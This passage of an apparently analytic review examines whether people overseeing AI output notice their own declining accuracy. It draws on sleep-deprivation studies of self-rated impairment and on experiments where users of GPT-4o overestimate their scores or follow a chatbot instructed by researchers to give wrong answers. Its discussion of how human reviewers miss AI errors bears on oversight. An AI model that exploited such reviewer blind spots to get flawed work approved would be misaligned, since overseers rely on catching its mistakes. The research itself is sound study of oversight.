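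Suppose the same four people had started with estimates of 14, 17, 13 and 17. The correlation between their estimates and their scores would be about 0.31, which is typical of real people. If each of them then lowered their estimate by four when their score fell by four, they would all track the decline perfectly. People can therefore be fully aware of a change when the correlation is low, and unaware of it when the correlation is perfect. Refutations of the dual-burden account are limited in the same way, because even if low scorers monitor themselves as well as high scorers do, that doesn't show that a high scorer whose performance is declining will notice.

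*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which looks for the effect in AI systems that write code, distinguishes two versions of it. The usual version compares participants with one another. The other looks within a single participant and asks whether they overestimate themselves more in the domains where they perform worse. This second version is closer to the question of whether overseers notice their own decline, but it compares performance across subjects instead of across months. A programmer who overrates their Rust and judges their Python accurately may or may not notice when their Python gets worse.

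The puzzle study by McIntosh and colleagues offers a hint about whether people notice changes in their own performance, though it wasn't designed to test this. Participants' average score rose with practice from 55.8 on the baseline puzzles to 77.5 on the main ones, but their average estimate of their main score was 62.4, much nearer to the baseline. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that people may not have fully accounted for their own improvement. They didn't ask for an estimate after the baseline puzzles, so the change in self-ratings can't be calculated. The Moscow predictions barely changed in the year when grades dropped, but they came from a different class of students each year. Both results would fit with people being slow to notice changes in their performance. However, the puzzle-solvers were improving within a single session, while an overseer would have to notice a decline over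 weeks or months.

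## Experiments on tired people's ratings of their own impairment

Calibration research mostly tests people once, but sleep researchers test them repeatedly after keeping them awake or cutting their sleep short, and ask them each time how sleepy they are or how well they are doing. The tasks are usually pressing buttons, doing arithmetic or steering a simulated car, all much simpler than checking an AI system's output.

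### The vigilance task and the sleepiness scales

The standard test in this field is the psychomotor vigilance task, which measures sustained attention. For ten minutes, a person waits for a signal and responds as fast as possible each time it appears. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, report that rested people rarely lapse and that practice doesn't noticeably improve scores. So someone who lapses more often than they did last week has almost certainly become less attentive.

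Researchers mostly use two scales for self-ratings, the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale and the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from "extremely alert" to "very sleepy, great effort to stay awake, fighting sleep". On both, people rate how sleepy they feel. In some experiments, people also rate how well they performed. This is closer to the question of whether overseers can notice their own declining judgment, since someone can feel sleepy and still do good work.

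A self-rating can be right in one way and wrong in another. It may move in the right direction, getting worse when performance gets worse, but by too much or too little. And even if a group's ratings fall by about the right amount on average, they may not show who is worst affected. Suppose two reviewers take a test with 20 planted errors, once when rested and once after a bad night:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
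|---|---|---|
| Errors caught when rested | 16 | 16 |
| Errors caught when tired | 14 | 8 |
| Own estimate when rested | 16 | 16 |
| Own estimate when tired | 12 | 12 |
| Tracking of decline | 2 | 0.5 |

C and D both correctly estimate that their scores fell, and their average estimate is close: a drop of four, when the true average was five. But C's estimate is twice C's actual decline and D's is only half of D's, so a manager comparing the estimates couldn't tell which of them to send home.

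### Fourteen short nights

A University of Pennsylvania team led by Van Dongen published the best-known of these experiments in 2003. The researchers studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 35 to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and kept the other 13 awake for three nights in a row. Participants did the vigilance task and other mental tests every two hours while awake, and rated their sleepiness.

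Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's review of the experiment, reports that lapses did not reliably increase in the eight-hour group. After two weeks, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two.

The lapses accumulated almost linearly. In the researchers' model, they depend on the total hours a person has spent awake beyond a limit of 15.84 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours, so they exceed the limit by about 2.2 hours a day, or 30 hours over two weeks. With four hours in bed, the total is 58 hours. The limit is an average and varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 hours.

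Sleepiness ratings rose at first and then nearly levelled off. Over the 14 nights, they increased by about one point on the Stanford scale in both the four-hour and six-hour groups, compared with more than two points over three nights without sleep. Soon gives the curve a shape parameter of 0.24, where 1 would be a straight line. If 0.24 is the exponent of a power curve, the first short night produced about half of the two-week rise. The researchers concluded that participants were largely unaware of their growing deficits.

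This conclusion is probably too strong, because participants rated how sleepy they felt. Someone might have felt no sleepier on day 12 than on day 4 and still have known that they were reacting more slowly.

Rough figures based on group averages suggest that the six-hour group did not badly underrate its condition. Under total sleep deprivation, sleepiness ratings rose in nearly a straight line, so if three nights without sleep added two points, one night added about 0.8 and two nights about 1.4. The six-hour group was as impaired as people who had missed one night and rated itself about one point sleepier, which is roughly in line with its lapses. The four-hour group was as impaired as people who had missed two nights but also reported an increase of about one point, which is too little. The problem was that the ratings stopped rising while lapses kept increasing.

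The ratings did not distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group. This result is also hard to interpret because each group had only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in sleepiness.

Results from other experiments differ on how performance declines over time. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. The three-hour group kept getting worse, but according to Soon, the speed of the five- and seven-hour groups fell at first and then seemed to stabilise. If performance levels off, a sleepiness rating that also levels off is correct. In an earlier week-long experiment, sleepiness ratings tended to change a day before performance did, and both changed most in the first two and last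 two days. So ratings do not always level off while performance keeps falling.

Practice can also hide a decline from the person it affects. The Pennsylvania participants did rapid additions and subtractions, which people get better at with practice. Van Dongen and Dinges report that the eight-hour group improved steadily over the two weeks, while the four-hour group barely improved until it got some recovery sleep. Someone in the four-hour group who compared their score with the previous week's would correctly have seen no decline, even though they were doing worse than they would have with enough sleep. An overseer who is learning a new codebase while getting more tired has the same problem, and can detect the effect of tiredness only by comparing themselves with someone who is learning the same thing rested.

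There is some evidence that several short nights are worse for self-awareness than one night with no sleep. In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, Boardman, Cross and colleagues examined whether people become less aware of their mistakes after sleep loss, because earlier studies had found that the brain's electrical responses to those mistakes weaken. In a thesis on the same subject, Boardman (2022) found that people noticed fewer of their errors after only three nights of restricted sleep, but not after complete sleep deprivation. One possible reason is that people who have been up all night know it and watch themselves more closely. This is discouraging for overseers because a run of short nights is much more common in office work than a night with no sleep.

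### When people rate their performance

Experiments that ask tired people how well they *performed* give more favourable results. *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation* (Boardman, Bei and colleagues, 2018) tested 40 adults who were kept awake on the vigilance task and on arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. Their performance fell on both tasks. They judged their speed on the vigilance task accurately throughout. On arithmetic they thought they were doing worse than they were, and the harder the problems, the more they underestimated themselves.

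By the measure used for overseers, the tired participants' tracking was about 1 on the vigilance task and above 1 on arithmetic. The arithmetic result is the opposite of the usual fear that tired reviewers underestimate their decline. It also runs against the hard-easy effect, in which people overestimate their scores on hard tasks.

After two nights of recovery sleep, participants erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how much their performance on the vigilance task had improved. An overseer who sleeps badly all week might therefore report the effects fairly well on Friday but overestimate on Monday how much a weekend of sleep has helped.

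Feedback could explain why people rated themselves more accurately on the vigilance task. The task usually displays each reaction time, so people can see themselves slowing down. In a 2003 experiment by Dorrian and colleagues, people working simulated night shifts monitored their performance moderately well. Their ratings were more accurate after a test than before it, and more accurate on tasks that gave them feedback. A reviewer who approves work with a defect that causes no visible error gets no such feedback.

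The wider literature is inconsistent. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) found 28 studies of the subject, only 11 of them suitable for a meta-analysis. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements Across Five Cognitive Tests* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) notes that some studies found that sleep loss makes people overconfident, while others found underconfidence, better accuracy or no effect. It attributes some of the disagreement to small samples and to differences in the tasks and in how researchers measure self-knowledge.

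In their own, much larger experiment, they randomly assigned 182 people to stay awake for one night or to sleep normally. Three times the next day, everyone took five short tests on a smartphone, covering reaction time, arithmetic, two kinds of memory, and naming the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. After each test they rated their performance from 1 ("very poorly") to 9 ("very well").

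The researchers tested whether people who scored above the median also rated themselves above it, because a self-rating of 7 has no correct value to compare it with. Rested people placed themselves on the correct side of the median 59% of the time and sleep-deprived people 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers put the probability that sleep loss makes a difference of more than ten percentage points at below 1%.

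This shows that one sleepless night does little harm to people's ability to place themselves, but mainly because they are bad at it to begin with. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of people on the right side of the median is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A share of 59% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found for self-ratings in general. A share of 55% corresponds to about 0.16. The comparison is also between different people, so it can't show whether anyone noticed a change in themselves. The average ratings are more relevant to that question, and they fell somewhat along with performance.

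Sundelin and colleagues also point out that a tired participant might judge a result against their rested level and call it awful, or allow for the missed night and call it decent. Both judgments could be accurate, but the ratings would be very different. Overseers who allow for a hard week would likewise give a reassuring rating without having misjudged anything. Asking them to estimate how many errors they caught out of 20 would avoid this problem.

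### Feeling tired as a clue

People don't observe their own accuracy directly, so they have to infer it. Sundelin and colleagues suggest that effort is one clue. Tasks feel harder after a bad night, and people tend to treat a feeling of effort as a sign that they are doing badly, whether or not they are. Someone who believes that sleep loss impairs thinking can also lower their self-rating just because they know they slept badly.

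Biggs, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Perception of simulated driving performance after sleep restriction and caffeine*, measured how people felt separately from how they drove. Twelve young adults came in on three afternoons, once after nine hours in bed and twice after four. Each time, they drove a simulator twice for half an hour. On the short-sleep days, they took a capsule of either caffeine or placebo between the drives. Every five minutes, they rated their sleepiness and predicted how well they would hold their lane over the next five.

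When participants had slept little and had not yet taken a capsule, their predictions of their driving correlated strongly with their sleepiness (0.76 and 0.85 on the two days). The predictions correlated less with how much the car actually drifted (0.56 and 0.46), and neither of these correlations was statistically significant. After the placebo and a half-hour break, participants felt less sleepy and expected to drive better, but their lane drift did not significantly improve. After caffeine, their driving returned to about its rested level, but they still rated it as worse than on the rested day.

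The experiment had only 12 participants, three of whom had corrupted or outlying data, so a correlation of 0.56 that misses significance is weak evidence of no relationship. Biggs and colleagues contrast the result with earlier experiments, including a 1994 calibration study by Baranski, Pigeau and Angus, in which sleep-deprived people judged their performance more reliably. The placebo result is still plausible, and it matters in practice because a break that makes a reviewer feel refreshed may raise their confidence more than their accuracy. Biggs and colleagues also cite research by Baranski and Pigeau which suggests that stimulants can make tired people overestimate themselves by masking their sleepiness.

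It is therefore hard to say how much people in any of these experiments noticed their own impairment. A participant who has been awake for 40 hours knows it. If they lower their rating every few hours because they know they must be getting worse, the ratings will move in the right direction even if they have no insight into their work.

### Finding the worst affected

Sleep loss consistently affects some people far more than others. Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 19 people stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, two to four weeks apart. Some hardly got worse while others lapsed constantly, and each person responded much the same way both times. Consistent differences between people explained 67.5% of the variation in lapses. People's rested performance explained less than a quarter of the differences in their performance without sleep, so an employer couldn't have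 identified the most vulnerable people from their normal work.

For *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness during sleep deprivation are stable and unrelated* (2003), Leproult and colleagues kept eight people awake for 27 hours on two occasions and tested them every hour. People who felt much sleepier the first time also did so the second time, and those whose performance suffered badly the first time suffered badly again. But how much sleepier people felt was unrelated to how much their performance suffered, so the people most vulnerable to sleep loss may not know that they are.

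A sample of eight people is too small to establish that a relationship is absent, because an observed correlation of zero is then compatible with any true correlation between about −0.7 and 0.7. The Pennsylvania researchers also objected that Leproult's team had smoothed its data before the analysis, which exaggerates how reproducible each person's pattern is. Their own repeated experiment nevertheless supports the main finding. When they analysed all their measures together, the differences between people fell into three separate clusters: how sleepy, tired and low they felt, how well they handled mental tasks, and how well they sustained attention. Someone could be badly affected in one of these and hardly at all in another. Later research that retested people after months and years likewise found that subjective measures agreed with each other, as did objective measures, but the two kinds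 did not agree.

Taillard, Moore and colleagues (2006) found in *Nocturnal sustained attention during sleep deprivation can be predicted by specific periods* that how alert people felt at particular times of day helped to predict their attention at night. This result is more hopeful, but it would be useful only if the same times of day are predictive for other groups of people.

The most detailed evidence comes from drivers. Nguyen, Dunbar and colleagues (2025), in *Poorer objective but not subjective driving performance in drivers vulnerable to sleep loss effects*, kept 32 adults awake for 29 hours and had them complete five one-hour drives in a simulator, starting 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25 hours after waking. Six times in each drive, a beep prompted the drivers to use nine-point scales to rate their sleepiness and their driving since the last beep.

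The researchers divided the drivers into a vulnerable group and a resistant group of 16 each, based on each driver's worst performance. The vulnerable drivers' average deviation from the middle of the lane grew by 39 cm between the third and fourth drives and by another 24 cm in the fifth. The resistant drivers' steering did not reliably change. Yet for the first four drives, the groups did not differ in how they rated their own sleepiness and driving. The vulnerable drivers reported being sleepier and driving worse only after 25 hours awake. Sleepiness ratings taken just before each drive never differed between the groups.

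When they rated their driving "okay", the midpoint of the scale, vulnerable drivers deviated from their lane position by an average of 77 cm and resistant drivers by 32 cm. In an earlier experiment on the same simulator, young drivers who had slept too little and drunk some alcohol deviated by 40 to 45 cm.

The vulnerable drivers knew when they were driving worse than before. Their steering explained 81% of the variation in how they rated their own driving, compared with 64% for the resistant drivers. But when their steering deviation increased by 10 cm, their rating worsened by only 0.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the resistant drivers.

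Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations and can't decide between them. Vulnerable drivers may underestimate their impairment, or resistant drivers may overestimate theirs. The second explanation must be at least partly right, because the resistant drivers reported getting worse while their steering stayed about the same. They probably felt sleepy and assumed that their driving had suffered. Some of the gap between the groups also comes from the method. The researchers sorted people by their worst drives and then compared them on those same drives, which makes the vulnerable group look more extreme than it would on a fresh set of drives. Critics object to the same practice in research on the Dunning-Kruger effect.

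Nguyen and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment in which Manousakis and others kept 18 people awake for 40 hours. Within a single person, sleepiness ratings correlated at 0.6 to 0.75 with reaction times and with physical signs of sleepiness such as microsleeps. Between people, the correlation was below 0.28. A manager would therefore learn more from an overseer who says "I'm sleepier than I was this morning" than from finding out that one overseer feels sleepier than another.

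Comparing each person with their own baseline wouldn't fully solve the problem, though. In the first four drives, the vulnerable and resistant drivers' ratings changed by similar amounts, even though only the vulnerable drivers' steering deteriorated. An employer watching for an unusually large change in someone's rating would not have seen one until the 25th hour. This is one reason to limit everyone's working hours instead of relying on people to say when they need to stop.

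### Ratings during long sessions

Overseers also tire within a single session, even after a good night's sleep. Van Dongen and Dinges report that sleep-deprived people have more than twice as many lapses in a 20-minute version of the vigilance task as in a 10-minute one, so they must lapse more in the second ten minutes than in the first.

The drivers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gave ratings throughout each hour. In the first drive, an hour after waking, they reported growing sleepier but did not rate their driving any worse. In every later drive, both groups rated their driving as worse the longer they drove. Within a drive, a person's steering explained 33% of the variation in their ratings in the first drive and 63% in the fourth.

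The 33% for rested drivers is less impressive than it looks, because with only six ratings per drive, two unrelated sets of numbers would produce about 20% on average. The 63% is well above that, but a shared trend could explain some of it. If a person's steering gets slightly worse every ten minutes, and they lower their rating each time because they know how long they have been driving, the two will agree closely even if the person doesn't notice any change in their steering. To rule this out, an experiment would have to hide the time from participants or vary the difficulty of the work unpredictably.

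Ratings thus seem most informative when people are very tired and least informative in the first hours of a normal day. That may only be because there is little to notice when performance is steady. It still matters for overseers, because a reviewer who needs to catch a small decline on an ordinary afternoon is closer to the situation in the first drive than in the fourth.

In one experiment, 23 senior trainees in emergency medicine read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, during the day and overnight. For each one, they decided whether to call in the team that treats a blocked heart artery. They were measurably sleepier at night, but the median accuracy of their decisions was 70% both times, and their confidence, correctly, did not differ significantly either. Feeling tired was therefore a false alarm, and rechecking the night readings because the doctors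 were sleepy would have brought no benefit. With only 23 doctors, though, the experiment could have missed a modest decline in accuracy.

### From vigilance to reviewing AI output

Reading electrocardiograms takes knowledge and judgment, so it resembles an overseer's work more than pressing a button does. Most of the other tasks mainly test attention. Attention matters in review, since a reader whose mind wanders for a few seconds can miss a wrong line. But a reviewer can also read every line attentively and still fail to work out that the logic is wrong, and the vigilance task doesn't measure that.

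Sleep loss may affect reasoning less than it affects attention, or affect it in ways that test scores don't show. In WSU News' *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the psychologist Paul Whitney says that sleep loss seemed to do little harm in laboratory tests of decision making but can lead to big problems in real life. Dickinson and Drummond (2008), in *The effects of total sleep deprivation on bayesian updating*, tested people on a judgment task both when they were rested and when they were sleep-deprived. They were right as often without sleep as with it, but they reached their decisions differently. An overseer in that condition could truthfully say that their accuracy hadn't fallen, and checks with known answers would confirm it. The change might cause errors only in cases that the new way of deciding handled badly.

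The amount of sleep loss also limits the comparison, because few people review code after 25 hours awake. The six-hour nights in the Pennsylvania experiment are much closer to ordinary life, and after two weeks of them the group's reported sleepiness roughly matched its lapses. However, the participants had no job, caffeine or alcohol, and researchers asked them about their sleepiness throughout the day. Overseers at work have deadlines and coffee, and usually nobody asks them how sleepy they are.

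Results from real roads suggest that ratings become less reliable outside the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies, in simulators and on roads, which found an average correlation of 0.46 between sleepiness and how well drivers kept their position in the lane. But one study that followed professional drivers on ordinary roads found no correlation, and another with shift workers found a small negative one. The differences may come from study methods, or from drivers slowing down and taking more care when they feel tired. If drivers compensate in this way, a weak correlation could mean that their self-monitoring is working.

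Specific questions may work better than general ones. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anderson and others in which shift workers drove a real car on a closed track after a night shift. Reports of particular difficulties, such as trouble staying in the centre of the lane, predicted near-crashes with an AUC of 0.88. A reviewer might similarly be asked whether they had to reread the same function several times or approved something they couldn't have explained. None of these experiments tested such questions on people reviewing AI output.

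The main limit on applying these findings to AI oversight is that people can usually feel tiredness. Skill can fade and standards can shift without any sensation, and habituation may produce a misleading one. An overseer who gradually stops checking will find the work easier and, if they take effort as a sign of doing badly, may conclude that they have become better at it.

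## Experiments on confidence and accuracy when people reason with AI

People who reason with an AI system can use its answer as a clue to their own accuracy, which the sleep-deprived participants could not do. This clue can mislead them, because a fluent explanation may make a problem feel solved when the answer is wrong. In several recent experiments, people worked on reasoning problems with access to a chatbot, and researchers compared how well they did with how well they thought they had done.

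### Law-school questions with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. A ChatGPT window running GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants had to send it at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right using the AI.

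Participants got 12.98 answers right on average but estimated 16.50. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so the typical participant would have done slightly better by copying every answer. The researchers classed 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT without questioning its output, based on participants' own descriptions of how they worked.

This first study had no group working without AI. For comparison, Fernandes and colleagues used the 3,543 people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested on the same questions for their research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, who averaged 9.45. For a second study, they recruited 500 new people, half to work with ChatGPT and half without, and promised a bonus for estimating one's own score accurately. After exclusions, 452 remained. The preprint gives these averages:

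| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 | |
| Actual score (out of 20) | 13.31 | 9.71 | 3.60 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 | 3.51 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions. Their metacognitive sensitivity was also about the same, and only a little better than chance.

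### Did the AI cause the overestimation?

*Computers in Human Behavior* published the final article, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, in October 2025. Aalto University headlined its press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, similarly reported that AI can improve people's performance while distorting their ability to assess it. The press release mentions that half of the participants worked without AI, but not that they overestimated themselves just as much.

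The preprint reports that people who worked without AI overestimated slightly more than people who used it. If AI had caused the overestimation, the people who used it should have overestimated more. The margin of error on the difference between the groups, calculated from the preprint's test statistics, is about 0.8 questions, so AI could have made overestimation a little worse or a little better, but a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

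The AI group seems less overconfident in its ratings of single answers. If the 0 to 100 slider is read as a percentage, people with AI were about 85% confident and right 67% of the time, a gap of about 18 points. People without AI were about 75% confident and right 49% of the time, a gap of about 27 points.

The two groups may differ in ways other than AI use. Fernandes and colleagues excluded five people from the AI group and 43 from the group without AI, nearly all for finishing too quickly. People who rush probably score badly and overestimate their scores a lot, so the group without AI might have looked even worse with them included. The researchers also don't say in the preprint whether they assigned people to groups at random.

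A better argument that the AI contributed to overconfidence relies on the hard-easy effect, in which people usually overestimate their scores less on easier tests. ChatGPT made the test easier, but overestimation didn't fall, so the AI may have added some overconfidence that offset the expected drop. Testing this would require a group that found the questions equally easy without AI, which the second study didn't have.

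Much of participants' overestimation of their own scores probably came from overestimating ChatGPT. In the first study, they thought afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18 of the questions, about four too many (18 is a rough average, because some people evidently entered numbers above 20). Their estimate of their own score was slightly lower. If ChatGPT had solved 17 or 18, the same estimates of their own scores would have been about right, even though participants would have been no better at judging their own performance. The study used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the four-question error is weak evidence about people who work with stronger systems.

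### The claim that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears

Fernandes and colleagues also reported that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished when people used AI. They based this on a statistical model with two equations. Each person i has a skill θᵢ, and

expected share correct = Φ(θᵢ)

expected self-estimate = Φ((θᵢ + b) / σ),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. The bias b is a general tendency to overestimate. The researchers call σ metacognitive noise. Both b and σ are the same for everyone in a group.

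In the second study, b was 0.63 and σ was 1.13 with AI, compared with 0.75 and 1.53 without it. Putting these values into the equations gives the estimates that the model expects from people at three levels of skill:

| Expected score (out of 20) | Estimate with AI | Overestimation with AI | Estimate without AI | Overestimation without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
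| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 |

Fernandes and colleagues count the Dunning-Kruger effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. With AI, σ was 1.01 in the first study and 1.13 in the second. Neither value was reliably different from 1, so they concluded that the effect was gone.

Dividing by a σ above 1 pulls every self-estimate toward the middle of the scale, so estimates rise less steeply than scores. σ adds no randomness, so the name "noise" is misleading. The same flattening produces the classic Dunning-Kruger plot when low and high scorers have equal insight. A σ above 1 therefore doesn't show that low scorers lack insight, nor does a σ of 1 show that anyone gained it.

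The evidence that AI changed σ is also weak. In the second study, the 95% interval with AI (0.93 to 1.36) overlapped with the interval without it (1.18 to 1.96), and the difference between the groups only just met the researchers' threshold.

The traditional comparison of low and high scorers still showed the effect. In the first study, the bottom group averaged 10.8 out of 20 and overestimated their scores by an average of 4.5, while everyone in the top group scored 16 and overestimated by an average of 1.7. This difference in overestimation was statistically significant in both studies. Fernandes and colleagues argue that general optimism alone could produce it. This is plausible, because someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than four.

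Low and high scorers differed less in their errors of self-assessment when they used AI, possibly because AI narrowed the range of scores. In the first study, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. In the second, scores had a standard deviation of 2.44 with AI and 3.59 without. When the best and worst scores are closer together, the errors of self-assessment will be closer too, even if people judge themselves as they did before.

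The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. In the second study, participants' estimates of their own scores were higher by 0.28 per additional right answer without AI and by 0.44 with it. Overestimation was therefore lower by 0.72 per additional right answer without AI and by 0.56 with it. The difference of 0.16 has a margin of error of about 0.22, so it may be due to chance.

If scores without AI follow a bell curve, the top and bottom quarters are about 9.1 questions apart, so their overestimation differs by about 9.1 × 0.72 = 6.6. In the first study, the top and bottom groups of AI users were only 5.2 questions apart. At the same rate of 0.72 per right answer, their overestimation would differ by 3.7, and the actual difference was 2.8. The narrower range of scores therefore accounts for about three quarters of the drop from 6.6 to 2.8. This calculation combines two studies,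 and the groups of AI users were far from equal quarters (110 people in the bottom one and 22 in the top). But it suggests that AI mainly reduced the number of very low scores, and may not have changed how low scorers judge themselves.

### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

Another conclusion in the press release is that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher on a questionnaire also overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Their actual scores were no better or worse than those of other participants.

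A correlation of 0.2 is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in about 56% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, the one who claims more technical knowledge also overestimates more. Ratings of practical skill with AI did not reliably correlate with overestimation in either study.

The technical knowledge was also self-rated. People who generally think well of themselves will claim both more knowledge and a higher score, which would produce this correlation even if knowing about AI had no effect. The researchers gave the questionnaire only to AI users. Giving it to the people who worked without AI would have helped to test this explanation, because generous self-raters should overestimate their scores with or without a chatbot. This evidence gives employers little reason to think that technically trained overseers will be worse judges of their own performance.

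### When the chatbot is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) controlled when the AI was wrong in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

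Participants with access to the chatbot, again GPT-4o, could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It included a short explanation with every answer.

The first experiment randomly assigned 121 people to work without the chatbot and 238 to work with it. People without it answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include the questions on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

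Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure exaggerates how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were common mistakes that some of them would have made without it. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, is a better measure of the harm.

Average confidence was about 12 points higher with the chatbot than without it (77.0% versus 65.3%), but accuracy was only about five points higher (51% versus 46%), because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, therefore grew from roughly 20 points to 26. Since Shaw and Nave assigned people at random, their experiment provides better evidence than the law-school studies that access to AI can make people more overconfident. But few people use a chatbot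 that is wrong half the time, and the margin of error on the six-point increase is about as large as the increase.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. On one question without the chatbot, accuracy was 47% with unlimited time and 33% with the limit. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. The time limit therefore reduced accuracy less when people used a correct chatbot (about 9 points) than when they worked without one (14 points).

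Time pressure didn't make people much more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. They followed 75% of them without a time limit and 72% with one. Time pressure mainly seems to have stopped people from working out the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. In the combined data, people under time pressure rejected and corrected only 6% of the wrong answers they received, about 12 percentage points less than usual, and rejected another 14% but still answered incorrectly. A hurried overseer might likewise suspect a problem in a piece of work but not have time to identify it.

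In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly 46% of the time, compared with 31% for the other group.

Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy below the 64% they scored on the question they answered without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If most of the effect came from the feedback, the result would be hard to reproduce in AI oversight, because silent defects give overseers no feedback.

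### Is it a mistake to defer to the AI?

Shaw and Nave concede that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their participants had some reason to trust the chatbot, because it looked like the ordinary one and, in the first two experiments, nobody told them which answers were wrong. Someone who can solve 46% of the questions alone but believes the chatbot solves 95% should follow it unless they have a strong reason not to, and 77% confidence would be modest. Their only mistake would be a false belief about this chatbot, which the researchers had deliberately made unreliable.

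This is a good defence of the participants, but it doesn't help an overseer. Someone who always accepts the output of a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but they will catch none of its errors, so their employer would get the same result without them. The value of oversight depends on how much more often a person rejects wrong output than right output.

In the first experiment, when participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. If overseers rejected answers at the same rates while reviewing 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 10 of the 50 wrong answers and 69 of the 950 right ones. Only about one rejection in eight would be justified. The overseers could easily conclude that the AI is nearly always right and that they are nearly always wrong to doubt it,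 even though they had missed 40 errors.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

An AI's explanation might help people spot its mistakes, or it might just persuade them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Most participants knew little about the subjects and had to judge from the explanation how likely the answer was to be right. The systems, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, answered between 50% and 63% of the selected questions correctly.

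In the first experiment, people read the systems' usual explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. According to Koch's summary, longer explanations also didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised confidence in both, which makes it harder for a reviewer to decide which answers to check more closely.

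Explanations can also be made more informative. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these are a fairly good guide to whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to these probabilities, so that an explanation sounded unsure when the answer's probability was low. People then judged the answers more accurately. Koch also cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's metacognition by showing where their reasoning differed from the AI's.

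*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The researchers gave 559 people ten law-school questions and an AI that answered five of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third group had to read the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

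All three groups overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, by 1.7 questions when they saw only the AI's answers, 2.0 when they also saw summaries of its reasoning, and 2.4 when they saw its full reasoning. People's confidence only weakly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones (AUC between 0.56 and 0.59). Those who saw summaries or full reasoning trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use than those who saw only answers, but did not score higher.

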